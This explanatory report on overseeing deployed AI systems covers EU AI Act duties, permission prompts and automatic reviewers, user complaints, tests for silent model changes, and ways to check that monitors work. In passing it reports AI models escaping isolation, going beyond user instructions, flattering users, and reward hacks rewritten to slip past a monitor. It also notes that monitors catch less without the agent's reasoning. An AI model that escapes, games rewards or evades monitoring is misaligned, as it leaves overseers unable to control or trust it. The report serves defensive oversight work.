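Requiring the engineer's approval before the agent could post might have prevented the incident, but only if the engineer had recognised the bad advice. The colleague had a chance to reject it and didn't. A monitor that tracked only the agent's actions would have recorded a harmless-looking forum post, because a person made the change that exposed the data. An alert on sudden changes in who could read sensitive data would have been more useful, and would have worked whether an agent or an employee made the change.

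### Duties to oversee, suspend and report in the EU

The EU AI Act requires organisations to be able to intervene in high-risk systems. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and bring it to a safe stop | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
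| 26 | Deployers | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

The two dates apply to Articles 14 and 26 in the same way as to the logging duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected.

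The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a fairly low threshold for suspending a system. Deployers must suspend use when they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if they haven't found the cause. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems actively and systematically after sale, in proportion to the risks. Providers can use data from their customers, according to the original text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024). They may need this data because they may never see the decisions that a bank or an employer makes with their system.

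Article 73 sets time limits for reporting serious incidents, not for stopping the harm. Under the general rule described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* gives shorter limits of 10 days if the incident may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement. The Commission's draft guidance also proposes that companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73.

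The start dates for Articles 72 and 73 are less clear in practice than in the table. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they kept the original date. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is postponed, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor or report on until the later dates.

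The Act also leaves out many systems. A share-trading router, a general chatbot and an internal coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk in the uses described above, so these duties might not have applied in any of the three incidents even if they had been in force.

### Overseers without the time or knowledge to intervene

A company can give a human overseer the authority to stop a system but no realistic chance of knowing when to. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Their other example is a bank whose agents check new clients. When a monitor flags a case, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client, and being quick at sorting alerts doesn't help much with that.

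Srikumar and Nguyen propose dealing with the lack of time by matching monitoring to risk. An agent that summarises meetings needs much less attention than one that checks loan applications. A team that can read 60 sessions a day could read three from each of 20 agents, or 30 from each of the two most dangerous. If it reads only those two, it may miss a serious fault in an agent it wrongly considered safe.

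Others argue that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of relying on people to watch them. An agent without access to payments can't make a bad payment, even if its overseer is tired. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter but reply that they work only against failures that designers can predict. The Hugging Face incident supports both sides, because tighter isolation would have made the agents' escape harder, and monitoring was needed once the isolation failed.

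Default pauses and automatic limits also reduce how much an overseer has to know in a hurry. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without understanding Power Peg, then looked for the fault while the system was off. Deciding whether it is safe to restart is harder, but by then the harm has stopped and there is time to ask an expert.

This works less well for errors that don't look like emergencies. A loan officer who sees one unfair refusal among hundreds of reasonable ones has no obvious moment to stop the system. Knowledge of the subject matters more here, as it seemed to in the experiment with programmers. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers and give them the support they need. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many decisions one person may oversee, so a company could appoint a well-trained loan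 officer and still give them only ten seconds for each case.

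## What users can see, report and stop

A user often has only one session to watch, while a company's overseer may have hundreds of cases to check. Users have the most control over their own sessions, which they can redirect or stop. They can also give the operator evidence of a fault and test from outside whether a provider has changed its model, but they have very little control over the provider.

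### How people supervise a coding agent

For most of its history, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command or change to a file. Users could also turn on automatic approval, and could interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.

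Anthropic concludes that people at first check each of an agent's actions in advance, but with experience they let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the same figures more skeptically and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

The rate per turn can also be misleading, because a turn without approvals may contain many more actions. If a new user's turn contained five actions and an experienced user's contained 20, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.45 per 100 actions, even though the rate per turn had nearly doubled. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

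Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user was adding technical information or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the published categories don't count those separately.

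Users also have little time to step in during an ordinary turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, and few will watch a screen throughout the longest turns. By January 2026, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, whereas the equivalent figure the previous autumn was less than 25 minutes. Across Anthropic's programming interface, through which other companies build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

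### Why permission prompts stop working

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful person will still approve 99.9% of them.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. They worked on coding tasks and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

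Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a system that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 and raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, which it did for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. But the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

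Auto mode does worse on mistakes that agents make by themselves. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer model detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

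Engineers show the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's explanations can't persuade it. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, a session with 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. A false block does little harm because the agent can usually try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

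Permission prompts can still be useful if they are rare and concern something the user has an opinion about. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single commands. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions through its programming interface are irreversible, which would be one or two in a session of 200 actions. An agent could ask the user about the plan and those few actions, and leave the rest to software.

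Asking users to approve every action leads them to turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

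### Pauses and alerts for OpenAI's customers

In products that support automatic intervention, OpenAI's monitoring system can pause a conversation and show the user information to review, NDTV Profit reports. Business customers can also alert their security staff by setting up webhooks, which are automatic messages from OpenAI's system to the customer's own software.

A pause and a webhook protect against different people. A pause helps when an agent has obeyed instructions hidden in a web page, because the user wants the agent to stop. It does much less against an employee who is using the agent to steal a customer list, since that employee would review the warning. A webhook sends the warning to someone else, who can also check whether the employee had permission.

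But the customer has to set up the webhook and have someone ready to respond. At a company without webhooks, the user may be the only person who learns of the problem, because OpenAI's staff don't routinely see these cases. If the agent pauses overnight, that may stop the harm, but the work will wait until the user comes back.

### Complaints, ratings and signs of frustration

Users also help operators find faults that affect many people. Their evidence comes in three forms.

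| Evidence | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Can include the exact steps that reproduce a fault | People who don't notice the fault or don't bother to report it |
| Rating | Easy to count for each version of a model | The reason for the rating, and faults that users like |
| Signs in the conversation | Includes people who never complain | People who leave at once, or who believe a wrong answer |

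A fault that affects few people is hard to detect from the total number of complaints. Suppose a service has 2 million sessions a day and users complain about one in 2,000, or 1,000 a day. A fault then affects 0.8% of sessions and makes users ten times as likely to complain about them. This adds about 72 complaints a day, which staff could easily mistake for ordinary variation. If the fault spreads to 16% of sessions, it adds 1,440 a day, which would be obvious. Staff would do better to sort complaints by version, type of server and symptom, because 72 similar complaints stand out far more than a 7% rise in the total.

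Ratings are easier to collect, but they reward answers that people enjoy, as OpenAI learned when it had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o.

OpenAI has also looked for evidence in the conversations themselves. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model picks out past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and groups similar failures so that researchers can see patterns.

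Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan gives this ratio without the underlying rates, which also matter. Suppose 10% of conversations worsen, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. A reviewer who read only the worsening conversations would find twice as many violations per hour as one who read the others, but 96% of those conversations would contain none, and the reviewer would miss 82% of all violations. A worsening mood is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to read first, but it is a poor test of whether a model is behaving well.

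Some of the failures would have been hard to find without users' reactions. One user asked for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and reported the loss. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help. Each reply was harmless by itself, and the user's annoyance revealed the pattern.

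The method works on stored conversations, so it can't help the person who has just lost their data, but OpenAI can use the results to write new tests or live checks. The method covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. If people who discuss illnesses or confidential work are more likely to refuse, it will find fewer of the faults that affect them.

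It also misses users who are content with a bad answer, as flattered users usually are, and people outside the conversation who are harmed. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT gave a user increasingly aggressive advice on how to make a girl cry. The method found this only because the user became anxious about the girl's response.

More capable models did better at this work. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older models o3 and o1, and its severity scores were closer to the experts'. Real traffic contains a smaller share of bad conversations than the test set did, so a larger share of flags would be false in practice. Sheahan says OpenAI uses users' mood only to find conversations worth examining and doesn't train models to improve it. Such training could produce another sycophantic model.

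### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

The misdirected requests at Anthropic in August 2025 were one of three faults that users complained about. On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious errors in code. At about the same time, engineers changed how Claude chooses its next token. The change exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, and the bug sometimes removed the most probable token from the options.

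These faults affected users differently, so their reports seemed to contradict each other even though all of them could be true. Around 30% of people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The routing software tended to keep sending a person's requests to the same servers, so some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong.

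Anthropic had been relying on benchmarks, occasional manual checks and first releases to small groups of users. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it could appear or vanish depending on which operations had run before it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could fail once and then work. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when the routing fault spread, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

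Anthropic removed the faulty setting on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters before each release. It also replaced the approximate method for choosing tokens with an exact one, which is slightly slower, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening users' privacy. The character test is a fixed rule that takes almost no resources to run and would probably catch the same fault again, but it would miss a wrong answer written in ordinary letters.

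### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

Anthropic traced the complaints of spring 2026 to three changes, including the one that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

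On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had found no harm. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Complaints played a different part in each case. Anthropic chose the lower default deliberately, and it could not have learned from any test whether its customers preferred speed or quality. In the case of the deleted reasoning, users found a bug that staff had trouble reproducing. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to isolate, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as customers.

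The company began to look into complaints in early March but did not publish an explanation of all three changes until 23 April, 50 days after the first. Nolan (2026) reported widespread complaints on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Until the explanation appeared, most users had no good way to tell whether Claude Code had got worse or they had just had a bad week. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, concluded afterwards that the complaints were about real problems. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open with its users.

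### Testing whether a service has changed its model

A company that offers a model over the internet can change it without telling customers. It might store the model's numbers less precisely to save money (quantisation), or train the model further. Customers see only the answers, which vary even when the model has not changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only the answers:

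1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects an average of 10 answers to each from a reference. This can be a model whose parameters are public, or the same service at an earlier date.
2. The tester collects the same number of answers from the service, with the same settings.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token.
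4. It uses these counts as the similarity k in the formula for MMD, and judges the result by random shuffling, as in the drift test.

For two answers y and y′ of up to L tokens, the similarity is

k(y, y′) = number of positions i, from 1 to L, at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ.

Suppose that, on average, two answers from the reference agree at 12 of 50 positions, two answers from the service also agree at 12, and an answer from each agree at only nine. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the models were the same, the result would be close to zero.

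With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected the typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations were several levels of quantisation and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantisation. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected when one model was replaced with another, except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

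In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had published. Some services differed from the published model as much as a different model would. Each test cost between 14 and 93 cents on the most expensive service.

A different model isn't always a worse one. On coding problems, the measured difference between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that nobody shared the results with the company before publication. The code and a million of the models' answers are public, so others can repeat the work.

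For a closed model like Claude or GPT, the tester has to compare new answers with earlier ones from the same service. Someone who starts collecting answers after noticing a problem therefore has nothing to compare them with. Earlier answers also can't show whether the service was working properly when it gave them.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, that needs only one answer to each prompt from the service, but about 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to agents by repeatedly giving the model the same kinds of task and comparing how often it chooses each tool. This could reveal a change that affects an agent's choice of tools but barely affects its prose.

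### Tracking token probabilities

Checking for changes every hour requires a cheaper test. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer, and these contain far more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send only the letter "x" and ask for a single token back. The probabilities vary a little between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in groups, so the program averages them over several requests. If āᵢ is the average logarithm of the probability of token i in each of two periods, and n is the number of different tokens, the test statistic is

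S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(period 1) − āᵢ(period 2)|.

For example, if a token's probability falls from 50% to 40%, its logarithm changes by 0.22. The program shuffles the samples, as in Model Equality Testing, to estimate how large S would be by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They made each version by removing some of a model's parameters, adding noise to some, or training the model a little further. In the table, a score of 1 means a method always rated an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

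| Method | Sent to the model in each round | Score | Cost of one round an hour for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra quiz | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, with answers of 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | The letter "x", with an answer of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The cost saving is certain, but the advantage in detection over the algebra quiz is less certain because the margins of error overlap. Each comparison in this experiment also used ten rounds from each model, so running one round an hour doesn't give a complete new test every hour.

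Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. They sent each service a request every hour and compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, so a change could take most of a day to show up clearly. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per 14 months of monitoring a single service. They counted a change only when S exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so they probably missed many smaller changes.

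Nobody has confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. One of the 37 was probably only a change in how the service converted tokens into text. Without the providers' help, an outsider can't calculate what share of such a monitor's alerts are real changes, or tell whether a change came from a new model or new hardware.

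Providers can also make the method harder to use. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. That would raise the yearly cost of tracking from 14 cents to only about $1.70, but a provider could end the tracking by no longer returning probabilities.

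A newer method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoids this problem by using prompts to which two different first tokens are almost equally likely. After even a tiny change in the model, the tester may see one of those tokens much more often than before. They report that such prompts are easy to find for most services, and that the method performs about as well as the best methods that use probabilities and costs one-thirtieth as much as existing methods.

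None of these tests would have helped much with Anthropic's faults. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, 24 hourly requests had less than a one in five chance of including a misrouted one, and a single odd response would hardly have moved the average. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, while the programming interface that such a tester would use worked normally. Chauvin and colleagues also mention three incidents in 2025 in which the version of xAI's model Grok on the social network X received altered instructions. A test of Grok through its programming interface might have missed those too. Customers therefore need to run at least some tests through the product they use for their work.

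### Status pages and public trackers

Many providers have a public status page, which typically lists outages and high rates of failed requests. Users can check it to see whether a service is down, but it is much less useful for detecting changes in quality, since a server that returns a bad answer has still completed the request. The provider also decides what to post, so users can't learn of a fault from the page before the provider has recognised it.

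Independent trackers give the same questions to several models every day and publish the scores. They can catch a large fault that the provider has missed, but detecting a small one takes many questions. If a model normally gets 80% right, a tracker would need about 2,900 independent answers from before a change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall. Repeating the same questions would reduce that number, but a tracker that checks many models every day needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises it.

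The cost soon becomes a problem for volunteers. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They suggest saving money by running a test of token probabilities all the time and a full set of questions only after that test finds a change.

A customer who finds a change can't make the provider undo it. If the model is open-weight, the customer can switch to another company that offers it or run it on their own computers. If the model is closed, they can switch to a different one or report the change to the provider, including the prompts, the answers and the hour when the answers changed.

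## Testing whether the monitoring works

When a monitor raises no alerts, the system may be safe or the monitor may not be working. In 2017 Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack, but it could not read encrypted traffic because its digital certificate had expired. On 13 May attackers got into the website where people dispute their credit reports and copied personal data over encrypted connections for about 76 days, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate and recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the website offline the next day.

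The monitor had stopped working long before the attackers arrived. GAO dates the expiry to about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) says the device had been inactive for 19 months.

A lack of flags can be a sign that a monitor has failed. The two-stage monitor in the earlier example sends staff about 19 flags a day. If it is working and traffic is normal, the chance of a day without any flags is less than one in 100 million, so such a day almost certainly means a fault. But alerts at the highest severity may come months apart, so their absence is little evidence either way. To check the monitor in the meantime, engineers can have software send a harmless test case through it every hour and page someone if no flag comes back. Sending an encrypted test file past Equifax's device once a day would probably have exposed the expired certificate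 within a day.

### Counting what the monitor covers

A coverage count should start from a list that the monitoring team didn't write. Finance staff have the bills for AI services, and security staff know which programs hold credentials for calling a model. Any system that appears in those records but sends nothing to the monitor is a gap.

Operators need to measure monitoring coverage by both systems and traffic. If 48 of 50 systems send records to the monitor, coverage by system is 96%, but the other two could carry half the traffic. Measuring only traffic can hide a gap in a little-used but important system. An agent with 200 of a company's million daily sessions accounts for 0.02% of traffic, yet it may be the only one that can change the payroll.

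*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that high coverage in one category can leave important gaps elsewhere. It cites OpenAI, which reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. That coverage didn't help with the Hugging Face incident, which began in evaluations where the relevant monitors weren't running. A 2026 outside review of OpenAI's monitoring found that some traffic meant to be watched had gone unreviewed. The reviewers estimated that 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The two percentages cover different traffic and different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a coverage figure means little unless the operator explains what it is a percentage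 of.

### Planted faults, replays and drills

Engineers can measure a detection rate by planting a known number of faults. A lender could copy 100 old loan applications, delete the incomes and send the copies through the live monitor without acting on the decisions. To test the monitoring of agents, OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, which are session records written to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take.

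Tests should track each attack until a person has dealt with it. Suppose engineers plant 100 attacks. The monitor flags 90, a later filter passes on 70 of those, and reviewers escalate 50. The monitor's detection rate is 90%, but the whole process catches only half of the attacks. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (Charnock et al.) criticises Anthropic for publishing only the monitor's detection rate. It adds that Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively tested its summaries and human review, and that it sometimes changes filters without measuring how many real cases they then miss.

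Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. A monitor that catches 20 out of 20 planted faults could still miss up to 14% of such faults, at the 95% confidence level. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. In a test that Charnock and colleagues describe, Anthropic's monitoring of training reliably caught about 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to earn a high reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic then had a model rewrite the detected hacks repeatedly, using the monitor's reasoning as feedback, and about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard. The detection rate for a model that tries to hide its behavior probably depends on how much the model can learn about the monitor.

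The test also needs to give the monitor the same information it has in live use. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which monitors caught 52% of cases on average without the agent's written reasoning and 80% with it. A company that tests its monitor with the agent's reasoning but runs it without that reasoning would overestimate how many cases it will catch.

Replays of past incidents use real events, but they can show only what someone recorded. In the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI later replayed through its new monitors, investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the session records. Engineers who have 10 past incidents could use five to improve the monitor and keep the other five for testing it. They should repeat the replays whenever they change a threshold, a filter or the reviewer model, because an update that removes false alarms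 may also remove a real alarm.

Neither a planted session record nor a replay shows whether anyone can stop the system at three on a Sunday morning. That takes an unannounced drill:

1. Someone outside the monitoring team starts an agent in the live environment, with instructions to contact a forbidden but harmless address that security staff control.
2. One manager knows about the drill and can call it off if a real incident begins.
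3. The clock runs until someone on duty halts the agent with the same control they would use in an emergency.
4. Afterwards, staff check that the agent has really stopped and that they can restart the service safely.

A drill that ends when someone answers the page might not reveal that the engineer on duty lacks permission to halt the agent. Advance notice would also spoil the result, because people would stay near their computers. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors of nuclear material, medicines and food already make unannounced visits, but AI companies may resist such visits because they can interrupt expensive training runs. Even five successful drills in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, so drills are more useful for finding particular faults than for establishing reliability.

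### Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions

Planted faults can test only for problems that someone has thought of. To look for others, people can read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no failures. Since a team needs to read about 3/q sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at a rate q, the highest rate that is still plausible is

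q ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

The monitor could therefore be missing up to about 1,000 failures in every million unflagged sessions. This estimate uses the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If n sessions contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends the rule only for samples larger than 30.

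The same guide advises researchers to ask how thorough the search for harm was. If reviewers recognise only half the failures they read, the limit doubles to 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million. A manager can estimate the share they recognise by mixing known failures into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. The sessions also have to come from the whole period and every kind of use, because a limit calculated from Monday's chatbot traffic doesn't apply to agents that run at weekends.

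A clean sample of 3,000 sessions is useful for faults that might affect one session in a few hundred, but not for very rare ones. In the earlier example, only 10 sessions in a million were bad, so an upper limit of 1,000 in a million is of little use. To show that the monitor misses no more than one in a million, people would have to read 3 million sessions. Reading even 3,000 takes 600 hours at 12 minutes each.

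Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more sessions from the agents whose missed failures would do the most harm. Suppose agents with access to passwords have 10,000 unflagged sessions a day. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of them and find no failures, the upper limit on the rate of missed failures is 0.3%, or about 30 sessions. The team should report that limit separately, because it doesn't apply to the other agents.

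### Comparing two lists of incidents

Operators can also estimate how many cases they missed by comparing two lists of incidents. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then checking what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents, staff report 10, and eight are on both lists. The monitor found eight of the staff's 10, or 80%. If it found the same share of all incidents, its 40 are 80% of the total:

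estimated total = 40 × 10 / 8 = 50.

The two lists contain 42 different incidents, so about eight more are on neither. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 staff reports. Eight out of 10 is consistent with a detection rate from about 44% to 97%, which puts the total between the 42 known incidents and about 90.

The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident the monitor catches is no more likely than any other to be on the staff's list. This is often false, because the monitor and the staff are both more likely to catch obvious incidents. Suppose there are 200 incidents, 40 obvious and 160 subtle. The monitor catches 80% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones, which makes 32 + 8 = 40. Staff notice a quarter of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, which makes 10. The monitor also catches 80% of those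 10, so eight are on both lists. These three numbers are the same as before, so the calculation still gives 50, but the true total is 200.

The estimated total can also be too high. This happens if staff report only problems for which they have seen no alert, because few incidents will then be on both lists. Staff should therefore report problems without first looking at the monitor's alerts.

In March 2026 OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged everything employees had independently reported. The number of incidents on both lists then equals the number on the staff's list, so the formula estimates that no incidents were missed. But GovAI objects that the result "tells us little" if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. In the example of 200 incidents, a monitor that caught all 40 obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones would flag everything such employees reported but miss 152 others.

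The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported 10 cases, a monitor that detects only 74% of cases would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. Employees can also report only what they see. The comparison covered coding agents that staff used in their own work, so it couldn't reveal the gap in the cybersecurity evaluations, where the Hugging Face attack began four months later.

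A better second list would come from a source that tends to miss different failures than the first. Network logs can show connections that a monitor of written reasoning misses. The method Sheahan describes starts from users' reactions, so it can find a failure even if the model's actions looked harmless. Two reviewer models from the same company make a poor pair, because they may misunderstand the same cases. With three sources, an operator can make a separate estimate from each pair. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least two of the sources probably aren't independent. Similar estimates don't prove that the sources are independent.

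### Time to detect, acknowledge and contain

Companies often summarise their response to incidents with three measures of time. One of these, time to detect, is the same as detection delay. The table shows how a team could improve each measure without making anyone safer.

| Measure | From | To | How to improve it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Start of the problem | First alert | Leave out incidents that the monitor never found |
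| Time to acknowledge | First alert | A person takes on the case | Accept every alert at once and read it later |
| Time to contain | Start of the problem | The harm stops | Close the case after blocking one account, while the attacker uses another |

Average detection time can make a worse monitor look better, because it leaves out incidents that nobody detects. Suppose a monitor detects nine incidents after 10 minutes each and a tenth after 30 days. Its average detection time is about three days. If it had missed the tenth incident, the average would have been 10 minutes.

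Time to acknowledge an alert is the easiest measure to manipulate. Rootly, which sells software for managing incidents, warns that engineers given a target for it will acknowledge alerts quickly but not necessarily deal with them properly. Starting the clock late also makes a response look faster. Equifax took its website offline a day after the first sign of an intrusion, but 11 weeks after the attack began.

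Even when reported honestly, average recovery times are poorly suited to judging improvements or trends. Davidovič showed this with simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google publication on keeping online services reliable. According to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*, the average appeared to get worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of runs for three companies, even though the simulated improvement always worked. This can happen because a few long incidents have a large effect on the average, and whether one occurs in a given period is mostly chance. Two engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, de Vesine and Luck, warn that average recovery times and incident counts also create perverse incentives. For example, a team can lower its incident count by reporting fewer incidents.

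It is more useful to list all the times for every serious incident and drill, including incidents that customers or outsiders found. The team then needs to compare those times with when the harm happened. If the harm always happens in the first minute, a team could halve its time to detect without increasing the detection gain. In the September 2026 escape at OpenAI, it took 18 minutes for a person to begin reviewing the alert, but that figure doesn't include the time until the model lost its internet access, which matters most for the harm.

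### Who should do the checking

The team that built a monitor knows best how it works, but it will tend to plant the faults it designed the monitor to catch, and a poor result reflects badly on its work. Another team in the same organisation can run most of these tests, provided it reports to a different manager. This may be the only option a hospital or a small lender can afford. A customer that buys monitoring from a vendor can plant its own faults instead of relying on the vendor's figures.

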